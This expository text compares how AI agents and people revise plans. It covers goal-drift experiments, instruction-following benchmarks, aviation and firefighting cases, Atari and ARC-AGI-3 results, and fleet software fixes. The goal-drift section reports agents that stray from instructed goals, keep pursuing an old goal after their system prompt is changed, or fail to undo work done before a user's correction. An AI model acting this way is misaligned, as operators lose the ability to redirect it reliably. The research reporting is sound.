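An agent can have a user's correction in its context window and still fail to update the work it did before the correction. In one task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user specified a different starting point, Randyland. The new request was in the context window in both the unsuccessful and the successful run. The unsuccessful agent registered the message but left the old starting point in the map's "From" field, so its comparison still described the old route. The successful agent changed the field,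 had the site recalculate both times and then answered.

In runs with several interruptions, each message added another necessary part of the request. Opus completed 5% of tasks with no message, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. DeepSeek-V3.1 rose to 21.2% with two messages and then fell to 20.6% with three, so it may have made poor use of the last one.

These figures do not separate failures caused by the interruption from failures caused by the task itself, because the comparison runs received the incomplete initial request instead of the full request from the start. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), a test for voice assistants, separates the two better. Each of its 20 scenarios has one version in which the request never changes and three in which the user reorders, withdraws or adds a task. All four versions start with the same request and tools. For example, a user might cancel a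 check because a relative has already supplied the answer.

Zou and colleagues tested no models from 2026, and newer models may do considerably better. Keeping a website's state consistent with a changed request also depends partly on careful checking, which a harness can require the agent to do.

### New instructions and trained habits

A new instruction can immediately replace an agent's stated goal. But training also gives the agent unstated preferences, such as for tidy formatting or truthful answers, and these continue to compete with the new instruction.

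*Inverse IFEval* measures how well models follow instructions that go against habits they learned in training. The tasks include writing code without comments, avoiding lists where a model would normally use them, and giving deliberately wrong answers. Overall scores in English ranged from 30% for the weakest model to 76% for o3, with GPT-5 at 74%.

| Model | Unconventional format | Deliberately wrong answers | Instruction changed midway |
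|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68% | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 75% | 78% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 47% | 90% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 0% | 50% |

Claude 4 Opus gave wrong answers on request more reliably than o3 but was much worse at dropping its usual format, so no single trait of "flexibility" explains this pattern. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Developers may want some resistance, since readily abandoning truthfulness does not make a model safer.

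An agent can also gradually stray from its instructed goal over a long task, which is called *goal drift*. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones over more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents drifted to some degree, seemingly in part because they became more likely to continue patterns in the context, such as their own past actions.

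Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with later models. An agent manages a fund in a simulated stock market, and its *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the top of the context window, says to maximise profit. Messages then urge it to care about emissions instead. The researchers measured drift by where the money was:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money serving the goal − money serving the rival goal) / total budget

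An agent with 75% of its budget in profitable shares and 25% in low-emission ones has a drift of 0.25. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B had essentially zero drift throughout 30 rounds, but the older GPT-4o-mini drifted.

The newer models resisted drift less reliably when they took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini continued in the wrong direction, even though the system prompt still set profit as the goal. The reasoning version of Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

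In other runs, the agent had instructions to reduce emissions until it reached a threshold and then switch to profit. Most of the newer models recognised when to switch. But when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after a long first phase, many put new money into profitable shares and kept the old low-emission shares, although the instructions required them to use the whole budget. As with the map's "From" field, these models applied the new goal to their next actions but did not undo the results of the old one.

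In the hardest test, the researchers had the agent pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote its system prompt to call for lower emissions without announcing the change. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while Claude's reasoning version usually switched. A person might also hesitate if the written rules had changed since yesterday, so explicitly announcing the change could work better.

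How well a model obeyed the system prompt over a contradictory user message was a poor predictor of its results in the other tests. The Gemini models mostly followed the user when the conflict came at the start, yet they switched reliably when the system prompt changed. Qwen3 handled the direct conflict fairly well but did poorly in the other tests. Each stock-market condition had only ten runs, and the tests included no models from 2026.

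The problem was milder in a simulated emergency department, where agents ordered a queue of patients and most models that inherited a drifted history recovered fully. Menon and colleagues suspect the simpler task helped, because sorting a queue involves fewer choices than managing a portfolio.

The emergency department example also shows why drift is not always a fault in the agent's values. The agent was told to put insured patients first, while pressure, including news of deaths, pushed it towards treating the sickest first. The study counted moving a dying uninsured patient to the front as drift. By the same measure, the delivery agent that stops for the cyclist without being told to would also be drifting. An agent that resists all such pressure will follow a good instruction more reliably, but Menon and colleagues warn that it may also be harder to correct when its goal is wrong.

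## How readily do human operators change their plans?

The driver in the bridge example changes plans as soon as a passer-by explains the tide. Real operators sometimes change plans that quickly, but at other times they explain warnings away and carry on. Which they do depends partly on what they expected to see, because a person who expects nothing in particular can't notice when events differ from expectations.

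### Noticing that a plan has failed

A fire officer once led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire at the back. The water did not work as he expected. He backed off and tried again, and noticed that the house was becoming very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out. The main fire was in the basement, and the floor collapsed within a minute of his order.

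The officer credited a "sixth sense". Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, suggest he noticed that the heat, the noise and the effect of water did not fit together as they had in the fires he knew. Another officer in the study waited for the white smoke that appears when water reaches the source of a fire. After about 30 seconds without any, he began to doubt that he knew where the source was.

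The *data/frame account* describes the steps from such a doubt to a new plan. A *frame* is the story or mental map that a person uses to interpret a situation, and it influences which observations the person treats as relevant. Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007), in *FOCUS*, distinguish several activities, which can occur in different orders. In a successful revision, a person might go through them like this:

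1. Notice an observation that does not fit the frame.
2. Question the frame, instead of preserving it by explaining the observation away.
3. Compare the frame with a rival, or search for a new one if no rival comes to mind.
4. Reframe: reinterpret the evidence, including observations dismissed earlier, and revise goals if necessary.
5. Choose new actions.

The officer in the burning house questioned his frame, then acted without a new explanation. Leaving the building was sensible under almost any explanation. A person can therefore abandon a plan before understanding why it failed, as long as a safe alternative is available.

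### Acting on recognition

Fire commanders rarely compare plans. Klein and his co-workers interviewed 26 commanders, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which a commander could have taken more than one course of action. Commanders relied on recognising the kind of situation at 127 of these points, compared options at 18, and had to devise a new option at 11. About 78% of the decisions took less than a minute.

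This is the basis of the *recognition-primed decision model*. An experienced person recognises a situation as typical and thinks first of a typical response. If the response seems doubtful, the person imagines carrying it out to check whether it would work. As with a trained policy, the situation leads directly to an action, but the commander also has expectations that can reveal a mistake. Only three of the 127 decisions, including the one in the burning house, came from a mismatch that made the commander reassess the situation.

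Smaller revisions were common. The researchers counted a change in a commander's understanding only when new information altered a goal or subgoal, and most incidents had three to five such changes. At a chemical plant, for example, the commander used water to cool storage tanks that might explode, then switched to foam to smother the fire. When he found chemicals seeping into the basement next door, he treated the fire as out of control again and called for more crews.

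These accounts come from memory, and the researchers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives. The researchers studied how commanders made decisions but did not assess whether the decisions were right. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how experts believe they revise a plan, but can't show how often experts miss a warning.

### Steering with the engines

Accident investigators can check a crew's account against recordings. On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner broke apart at 37,000 feet, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, which move the flight controls. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990) describes what the crew did next.

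The crew first treated the event as an engine failure and began the engine shutdown checklist. Then the flight engineer saw that the hydraulic gauges read zero, and the first officer said he could not control the aircraft, which was descending in a right turn. The captain took over and found that the controls had no effect. He reduced thrust on the left engine, and the wings began to level. The crew also tried a backup hydraulic pump, without success.

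An off-duty instructor among the passengers offered to help and reached the cockpit about 13 minutes after the failure. He went back to check the wings and reported that the control surfaces were not moving. The captain then gave him the throttles of the two remaining engines. Unequal thrust turned the aircraft, and raising or lowering the total thrust changed its pitch, so the instructor used one hand for each throttle. The aircraft lined up with a closed runway 6,600 feet long, and the captain accepted it because turning left towards the intended runway would have been difficult.

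The aircraft hit the ground 44 minutes after the failure and broke up. Of the 296 people on board, 111 died in the crash and another died a month later. The NTSB nevertheless judged that the crew had greatly exceeded reasonable expectations. In simulator tests, other DC-10 pilots could control the speed, direction or touchdown point of such a landing, but hardly ever all three at once.

Steering by thrust was closer to reframing than to replanning, because the crew gave the throttles a new function. No procedure covered a total loss of hydraulics, which the manufacturer, the airline and the regulator had considered too unlikely to need one. The closest training exercise simulated the loss of two hydraulic systems, with the third still moving the controls. But the pilots could draw on long experience. The captain alone had nearly 30,000 flight hours with the airline, and the instructor knew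 from landings without flaps that he would need engine power to control the descent. The NTSB also saw the crew's cooperation as evidence for the value of cockpit resource management, teamwork training that the airline had used for a decade.

### The cost of taking time to understand

A crew may have less than 44 minutes to change its plans. On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 flew into a flock of geese at about 3,000 feet after leaving LaGuardia airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all thrust. About three and a half minutes later, the captain landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived.

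According to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the first officer had just finished training on the A320 and found the right checklist at once. Airbus had designed the checklist for failures above 20,000 feet. It called for 300 knots to restart the engines, a speed the pilots knew they could not reach. They ran out of time during the first of its three parts and never got to the guidance on landing in water.

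The checklist required the crew to choose a landing site but didn't specify one. The captain ruled out LaGuardia and then Teterboro, another airport nearby. He later called a return to LaGuardia an "irrevocable choice", because a failed attempt would have left him nowhere else to land. He was confident that he could land on the river.

| Flight | Prepared in advance | Worked out in flight |
|---|---|---|
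| United 232 | Engine shutdown checklist, backup pump, teamwork training | Steering by thrust, using an extra pilot for the throttles |
| US Airways 1549 | Checklist for restarting the engines | Choosing the river, starting the auxiliary power unit ahead of its place in the checklist, using a smaller flap setting than the checklist gave |

The investigators also tested whether the aircraft could have reached a runway. Simulator pilots who knew what was coming and turned back immediately succeeded in 8 of 15 runs. The pilot failed in the only run that included a 35-second delay for recognising the problem and deciding what to do. A single run is weak evidence, but it suggests that a possible solution can be lost in the time needed to understand a failure. Rosenkrans (2010) notes in *Survival on the Hudson (Expanded Version)* that the investigators agreed that "fortuitous" circumstances helped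 everyone to survive.

### Explaining warnings away

The same ability to interpret events can lead operators to stick with a mistaken plan. *Fixation* means keeping an explanation that the evidence should have overturned. Sieck and his co-workers describe how people who are lost "bend the map", explaining away each landmark that does not fit. Misreading one landmark then leads them to misread the next, much as the taxi network made illegal moves after losing track of its position.

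A *plan continuation error* occurs when someone sticks to a plan even though conditions have changed. A case from Kosovo in 2002, which Sieck and colleagues used in their research, looks like one. American soldiers were escorting Serb students to college with two armored vehicles, which commanders wanted to replace gradually with air surveillance and a guard on the bus. After they withdrew the first vehicle, ridership fell from 60–80 students a day to 50–60. They withdrew the second two weeks later, and ridership fell to 10. The planners had expected a temporary drop, so the early decline did not contradict their understanding of the situation.

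The planners also did not realize that the students' parents were keeping them at home. They had assumed that the students were deciding for themselves. The Americans took a long time to discover the parents' role, and their cultural adviser, a Serb by birth, had not foreseen it either.

The researchers gave the case, without its ending, to 60 people: 20 civilians, 23 officers with almost no field experience in this work and 17 with such experience. About 73% identified the fall in riders as the main problem, but only three people suggested that families might be deciding for the students. The experienced group guessed no better than the others but asked better questions. Five of the 17 asked why the students had stopped riding, compared with three of the other 43. Five and three people, respectively, asked whether someone else was deciding for the students.

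The test was harder than the real situation in one way, because nobody could ask the students. Even so, people were on average slightly more confident that they understood the case after thinking aloud about it. Reasoning increased their confidence without supplying new evidence, as it does in belief entrenchment in language models, though that is a more specific fault.

The Einstellung effect also occurs in people, who can overlook a better solution because a familiar one still works. For example, someone with jars of 10, 50 and 4 litres can measure 32 litres by filling the largest jar, pouring off 10 litres and then pouring off 4 litres twice. The next problem has jars of 14, 32 and 4 litres and asks for 10 litres. The same method works, since 32 − 14 − 4 − 4 = 10, but 14 − 4 is much quicker. A person who repeats the long method gets the right answer, so they get no sign that a shorter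 one exists. In fixation, by contrast, the signs are present and the person dismisses them.

### What makes revision easier

More time allows people to consider more options. In the firefighting study, a fire at an oil pumping station took almost a week to contain. Of the 22 decisions made there, 12 involved comparing options or devising new ones, versus 17 of 134 in the other incidents. The difference can't be due to time alone, because the local crews had also never fought such a fire and usually decided as a group.

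Expertise has mixed effects. It gives people more precise expectations and, as in the Kosovo case, helps them ask better questions. But Sieck and colleagues also found that confidence in uncertain situations tended to rise with experience. In a separate comparison of five experts and six less experienced officers, both groups spent most of their effort filling in their existing explanations. Questioning made up 32% of the experts' relevant statements and 37% of the others', a difference too small to mean much. Nobody in either group pointed out a specific contradiction in the evidence.

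Changing the immediate goal can help people move past a wrong hypothesis. *FOCUS* describes a 1993 experiment by Kevin Dunbar in which participants started from a wrong hypothesis and tried to discover how genes control other genes. Those who kept looking for support for that hypothesis never found the answer, while those who set out to explain the results that contradicted it usually did.

Fatigue could make all these steps harder, but the two accidents are not evidence either way, because the crew of United 232 had just had a 22-hour break and both pilots of the US Airways flight said they felt rested.

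A colleague with a different view helps only if others listen. In Afghanistan in 2002, a provincial governor was meeting the Americans' adversaries to improve relations between the groups in his province. Most American officers who learned of the meetings concluded that he was hostile. In August, the governor hinted at his purpose to a junior officer, but others gave the officer's report little weight because of his rank. The information officer responsible for the area accepted the explanation only later that month, when a senior leader he trusted believed it.

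### Speed, goals and other people

Humans have an advantage partly because they learn quickly, but much of that speed depends on what they already know. The crew of United 232 worked out within minutes how to steer because they already understood how engine thrust affects an aircraft. The revaluation experiments showed that people can be slow when learning an unfamiliar layout.

Freedom to change goals matters more in the Hudson landing. The captain gave up reaching an airport, and with it any real chance of saving the aircraft, and he didn't need anyone to redefine success for him. His highest goal, keeping the people on board alive, probably stayed the same throughout. A planner could make a similar choice if its designers had ranked survival above reaching a runway. The driver who stops for the injured cyclist goes further by prioritizing a goal that was not part of the delivery.

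Some of the human advantage comes from working in groups. The instructor gave the crew of United 232 an extra pair of hands, and the senior leader in Afghanistan made an unpopular explanation credible. A fair test would therefore give a machine the same access to colleagues, or compare it with a person working alone.

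## How do people and machines compare in unfamiliar tasks?

Researchers can compare people and machines by having each play the same unfamiliar video game alone. Machines did much worse than people in tests up to early 2026, but by September the best language model was finishing new games in fewer moves than a typical person. The improvement came partly from better models and partly from what information the tests let the models retain.

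### Simplified Atari games

In the Atari game Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road full of moving cars. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) altered this and other games by overwriting values in the console's memory. In one version of Freeway the cars stand still, which should make the game trivial for anyone who understands it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) compares people with reinforcement-learning agents on 15 altered games. About 130 people each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes to set a baseline, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, or roughly 900 hours of play at 60 frames per second. Their weights stayed frozen in the test.

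The researchers measured the effect of each alteration as

change = (B − A) / |A|

where A is a player's score on the original game minus the score of random play, and B is the same difference on the altered game. A player who drops from 100 points above random to 40 has a change of −60%.

People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the alteration added police cars that chase the player, and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learned from screen images alone, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games. The table shows five of the alterations, with an older agent, DQN, for comparison.

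| Game and alteration | DQN, original | DQN, altered | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars stand still | 27 | 0 | 33 | 35 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies or falling coconuts | 9,669 | 19 | 6,244 | 0 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 92 | −2 | 94 | −3 |
| Pong, opponent stops after returning the ball | 19 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173 | 475 | 11,514 | 8,252 |

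In Pong, the computer opponent normally moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can locate the ball by watching the opponent. Many agents learned to do this and missed the ball once the opponent stood still. Like the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin, they had learned to rely on a correlation that no longer held when the game changed.

Agents that received a list of objects instead of an image coped better. Colour changes hardly affected them, and one design lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Most gameplay changes still caused large losses.

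The comparison favoured people in two ways. Blüml and colleagues chose games on which most agents did worse after the alteration and on which they expected people to do as well or better, so 10 out of 15 is not an estimate for altered games in general. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game, but the agents had no chance to. The results therefore show that the finished policies relied on the wrong features of the screen, but not that the agents' learning methods would fail on the altered games.

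Delfosse and colleagues' 2024 study provides evidence on that second question because they also trained new agents directly on the altered games. In Pong, an agent trained on the original game scored 16.0 on it and −12.6 on the altered version, while one trained on the altered version scored 18.1 on that version. In a version of Boxing with only one usable arm, the corresponding scores were 90.9, 1.9 and 82.2. Retraining would probably have repaired these failures.

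Training agents on an easier version of a game does not always fix their failures. When researchers removed the dangers on the way to the end of the level in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, the scores of the few people they tested rose more than fivefold, but agents trained on these versions still scored 0. The agents never reached the end of the level during training, so they never received a reward to learn from. People could guess where they were supposed to go, so they did not have to find the reward by chance.

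### Exploring before the test

Atari agents of this type have a policy but usually no separate world model. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, tested world models directly, and they tested language models instead of game-playing agents. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of growing plants and strategy games such as Nim. A player first explores a world without any goal or score, and can reset it to its starting state at any time. The player then moves on to one of three tests:

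- In the prediction test, the player sees a sequence of partly hidden pictures and chooses the missing part of the last one from six options.
- In the change test, one of the world's rules changes at some point, and the player has to say when.
- In the planning test, the player has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without resets.

There are 129 problems, three tests for each world. The researchers gave them to 517 people and to five leading models of 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. People scored higher in every world and on every type of test. The models' average scores rose steadily with their cost in 25 of the worlds but not in the other 18.

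Warrier and colleagues looked for an explanation in how the players explored. If a plant grows after a player presses a key, the key may have caused the growth, or the plant may grow by itself. The player can find out by resetting the world and waiting. Resetting and doing nothing for a turn each made up 12.5% of the distinct actions that people used, but together they made up less than 7% for every model. People reset at least once in each of the 43 worlds, while Claude never reset in 31 of them.

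People also tended to repeat much of the same sequence of actions after a reset, as an experimenter would when repeating a procedure with one step changed. The overlap between actions before and after a reset was 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Warrier and colleagues call the link between resetting and scores an association, since nobody has tested whether making a model reset more often would raise its score.

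The second reported difference is in belief updating. In the prediction test, a model sometimes identified a conflict between the pictures and a rule it had inferred while exploring, but still based its answer on that rule. The models that doubted a user's correction in the middle of a mathematics problem behaved similarly. This evidence comes from the models' written reasoning, so it shows that the error occurs but not how much of the gap between people and models it explains.

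The size of the gap also depends on how Warrier and colleagues defined human performance. About 20 people attempted each problem, and the human score is the 80th percentile of their results. They chose this percentile because some online participants made little effort. On a pass-or-fail problem, roughly five successes in 20 are enough for full marks. The human score therefore describes a good participant, while each model had only one attempt. People also watched a moving picture, whereas the models read grids of colour names.

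### Games without instructions

The best-known comparison of people and machines in unfamiliar tasks is *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a set of 135 games from a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The first level is easy, and later levels combine or extend what came before. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They require only basic ideas that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist, move and collide.

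A benchmark that counted only finished games would reward a program for trying everything. ARC-AGI-3 therefore scores each level by *action efficiency*:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions in a typical successful human attempt and a is the number the AI system used. Thinking does not count as an action. If people need 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25% for the level. An unfinished level scores 0, and the test stops any system that uses five times the human median number of actions. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last contributes 5/15. A system that finishes only the first level, using twice as many actions as people, therefore scores 1.7% for the game.

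This scoring makes poor results look worse than a count of finished levels would, but the models did poorly by any measure at the March 2026 launch. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%.

The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games is true in a limited sense. The foundation tested 486 members of the public, ten on each game, and kept a game if at least two of them finished every level at first sight. Many individual attempts failed, and OpenAI later estimated from the published logs that the average tester would have scored 48%.

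### A wrong theory that worked

Low scores do not reveal where a model went wrong, so ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. Coding assistants compared the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings. Three kinds of failure kept recurring:

- Most often, a model saw what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus discovered by its sixth move how to rotate a container and how to dip it in paint. It never combined the two to copy the pattern in the corner of the screen.
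- A model often mistook the game for one it knew, such as Tetris or Frogger, and wasted moves testing rules from that game. GPT-5.5 played a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout.
- A model could also finish a level without understanding why it had succeeded.

The replay of a game code-named ka59 shows the third failure most clearly. The game has two characters, which the player can switch between, and two outlines as targets. Opus read this layout correctly but wrongly concluded that a click teleports the active character to the chosen spot. The first level was forgiving enough for moves based on this theory to work, and Opus finished it in 37 actions.

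The second level required the real rules, which involve pushing objects and matching shapes. Opus extended its theory of the click instead of reconsidering it. It decided that clicking on a target fills it, never recovered, and scored 2.04% for the game. Its early success had seemed to confirm the theory, much as a delivery robot on its usual bridge gets accurate predictions that never expose its false belief about another bridge.

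The two models failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle quickly on one theory and act on it. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and often named the right one, but did not commit to it. In a game based on mirror images, GPT-5.5 described the mirroring, then considered Tetris, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. In terms of the data/frame account, Opus preserved a bad frame, while GPT-5.5 kept searching after finding a good one.

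ARC Prize does not say how many replays in this analysis showed each failure. GPT-5.5 also returned no reasoning in the official runs, so its traces come from a separate mode designed to draw out explanations. The test itself caused the models to lose earlier information, a more serious problem that emerged in July.

### Forgotten reasoning

A reasoning model works through a problem privately before it replies. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness deleted this reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold only about 42 pictures.

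OpenAI changed two settings for its model GPT-5.6 Sol. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and *compaction* summarises a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. On the 25 public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. The weights were the same in both tests, so much of what had looked like an inability to learn was a lack of memory, as if a person had to play while forgetting every thought after each move.

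OpenAI stood to gain from this result, and the public games are easier than the hidden ones. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that the company had not used the official test environment, which deliberately leaves out features specific to one provider. ARC Prize chose a plain harness because it wanted to measure the model, and a harness can contain a good deal of its designers' insight into particular games. In ARC Prize's early trials, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on one game without help and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University that let it search its past moves with code. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

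ARC Prize now reports both conditions. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes a Standard harness, which carries forward only whatever notes the model writes, from a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. In September 2026, ARC Prize gave results for both harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, using the 55 semi-private games that it keeps unpublished for testing commercial models. The table shows how the results varied with the model's reasoning-effort setting.

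| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, Astra did much better with more reasoning, probably because it had to work out its situation again from its notes before each move. With the harness that preserved its reasoning, it did almost as well at low effort as at maximum. Neither harness changes the model's weights.

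Astra also needed less experience of each game than people did. In the Provider Adapter run at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Models that learned a game's rules generally then played it about as efficiently as people, whereas ARC Prize had expected that AI systems would still need much more exploration than people to solve the games.

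The replays suggest how Astra did it. Its notes reduced each game to a compact code of objects, rules and planned moves. One entry recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west. Other systems go further and write the rules as a program. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one of these with a reported score of 100% on the public games.

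The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all play under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter score is fairer for comparing models with people, since people remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while people received about $13 in basic pay for each game they attempted.

Special preparation could explain part of the rise. In its paper, the foundation argues that developers' models had absorbed its two earlier benchmarks, perhaps through training on millions of similar puzzles. As evidence, it cites a Gemini model that used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned the code. ARC-AGI-3's hidden games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes such preparation harder but does not rule it out. ARC Prize reports no similar evidence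 for Astra.

### Wrong beliefs, spoken and written

Action counts measure how quickly a player succeeds, but not whether the player changed its mind while playing. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked people to think aloud while playing the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. They collected 144 completed games from 64 people and compared these with 119 successful runs by language models. Each model run used one of three harnesses and had publicly available written reasoning.

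One participant believed that a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change. The participant later found that clicking the shape's white end was enough, and withdrew the earlier explanation. Liu and colleagues counted withdrawn explanations like this one, along with failed attempts at a goal and slips such as clicking beside a button.

| Type of error | People: corrected or recovered | Models: corrected or recovered |
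|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief about a rule | 11 of 15 (73%) | 451 of 593 (76%) |
| Failed attempt at a goal | 916 of 1,002 (91%) | 728 of 822 (89%) |
| Slip in carrying out an action | 134 of 136 (99%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |

The rates for wrong beliefs look similar, but the human rate is based on only 15 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 89%.

The totals also do not show that models form 40 times as many wrong beliefs as people, because models write out their theories in notes and code, where anyone can check them, while people do not voice every thought. People also describe rules more loosely. Half of the human games included a description that left out details such as timing or distance, compared with 14% of the model runs. For example, someone who says only that an enemy "follows" the player makes no claim about the delay, so they cannot be wrong about it.

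A larger problem is that both counts come from successful runs. Suppose 100 players hold a false belief that makes a game impossible to finish. Forty correct it and win, and the other 60 give up. The true correction rate is 40%, but a researcher who examines only the winners will measure 100%. Most uncorrected errors in such records are ones that did not prevent a win. Opus's theory of the click in ka59 would not appear there, because that run failed.

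The selection also affects the two groups differently. People first had to finish a practice game within ten minutes, and anyone who gave up on a later game left the study. The runs for one of the three harnesses were also chosen for success, while the other two together had six failures in 75 runs. Without the number of players who dropped out of each group while holding a false belief, these records can't establish whether people or models are better at revising false beliefs.

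Familiar analogies appeared in 26% of the human games and 22% of the model runs in the study, so people also mistake new games for old ones. One participant took an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games and dropped the idea after trying it. Exploring without a theory made up 41% of people's information-gathering actions and 11% of the models', while both groups spent about half of those actions testing a specific hypothesis.

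The models also needed fewer actions to recognise rules. On average, people first showed that they understood a rule about 91 actions after it first took effect, compared with 24 for models with harnesses. People had been told that detailed commentary mattered more than speed, which may have encouraged them to experiment.

Memory seems to matter for keeping a correct belief as well as forming one. With the Standard harness, Astra later drifted away from 55 of the 221 rules it had correctly identified. With the Provider Adapter, it drifted away from 4 of 132. The Provider Adapter records show less of the model's thinking, so the true difference may be smaller.

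A better test would control the evidence a player receives. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, point out that a system may succeed after a failure because it learned from the failure or because it tried again. They propose stopping a run at a chosen moment and continuing it in several copies. One copy receives evidence against the current theory, and the others receive confirming evidence, irrelevant evidence or nothing new. If only the first copy changes the relevant part of its plan, the evidence caused the revision. Just before the second level of ka59, researchers could show one copy of Opus a click that clearly fails to teleport anything. The same procedure would work with groups of people, and it would not depend on who finished the game.

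### What the games leave out

ARC-AGI-3 is turn-based, so nothing happens until the player acts, and a model can reason for any length of time. The pilots who landed on the Hudson River had little time to act, and a model's efficiency in actions doesn't measure how well it would perform under a deadline like theirs.

The games are also deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. One failed prediction is enough to refute a rule. If a warehouse robot slips once, the floor may have changed or its wheel may have hit a drop of oil, so it has to weigh evidence from many observations. AutumnBench does include 17 worlds with random events, and the 2025 models did better in those than in the others, though Warrier and colleagues do not explain why. Chance may therefore not be the main obstacle.

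Finally, the games are closed-ended. Each has a built-in winning condition, and players know they have completed a level when they reach the next one. Players have to discover the goal, which is more than most benchmarks require, but they never have to decide whether it is worth pursuing. No game contains anything like the injured cyclist. ARC Prize says that the benchmark does not represent the complexity of the real world and that Astra's score is not a claim of human-level general intelligence.

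### Must a machine retrain for an unfamiliar task?

The altered Atari games support the claim that agents with a frozen policy for one task need retraining where people adapt, but Astra's results contradict the same claim about language-model agents. Without changing its weights, Astra worked out the rules and goals of dozens of unfamiliar games from what it had seen and its own earlier reasoning. It built a new world model during the task, which goes well beyond replanning.

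Training still determined how well a model could learn without being retrained. Under ARC Prize's official conditions, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, and these large gains came from changes in how developers trained the models. The games also draw on ideas the models had already learned in training, such as solid objects and simple physics, so playing them requires a new local model, Ω₁, but little new general knowledge, Ω₂. Liu and colleagues suggest that future tests include rules that defy familiar expectations, which would show whether a model can also revise its general knowledge.

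What Astra learns in a game still lasts only as long as its notes and saved reasoning.

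## How are deployed systems corrected once in service?

When a driverless taxi misreads a street, the correction must last and reach the rest of the fleet, because repeating the mistake could hurt someone. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs several thousand driverless taxis in American cities. Its recall filings and investigators' records show when a fault appeared, when a repair reached the cars and, in some cases, whether the fault came back.

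Waymo corrects its cars by installing new software. Waymo's filings do not show whether an update contains retrained networks or rewritten code. In both cases, engineers change the system in a separate process before it returns to use, so a comparison with a human driver can treat either kind of update as retraining.

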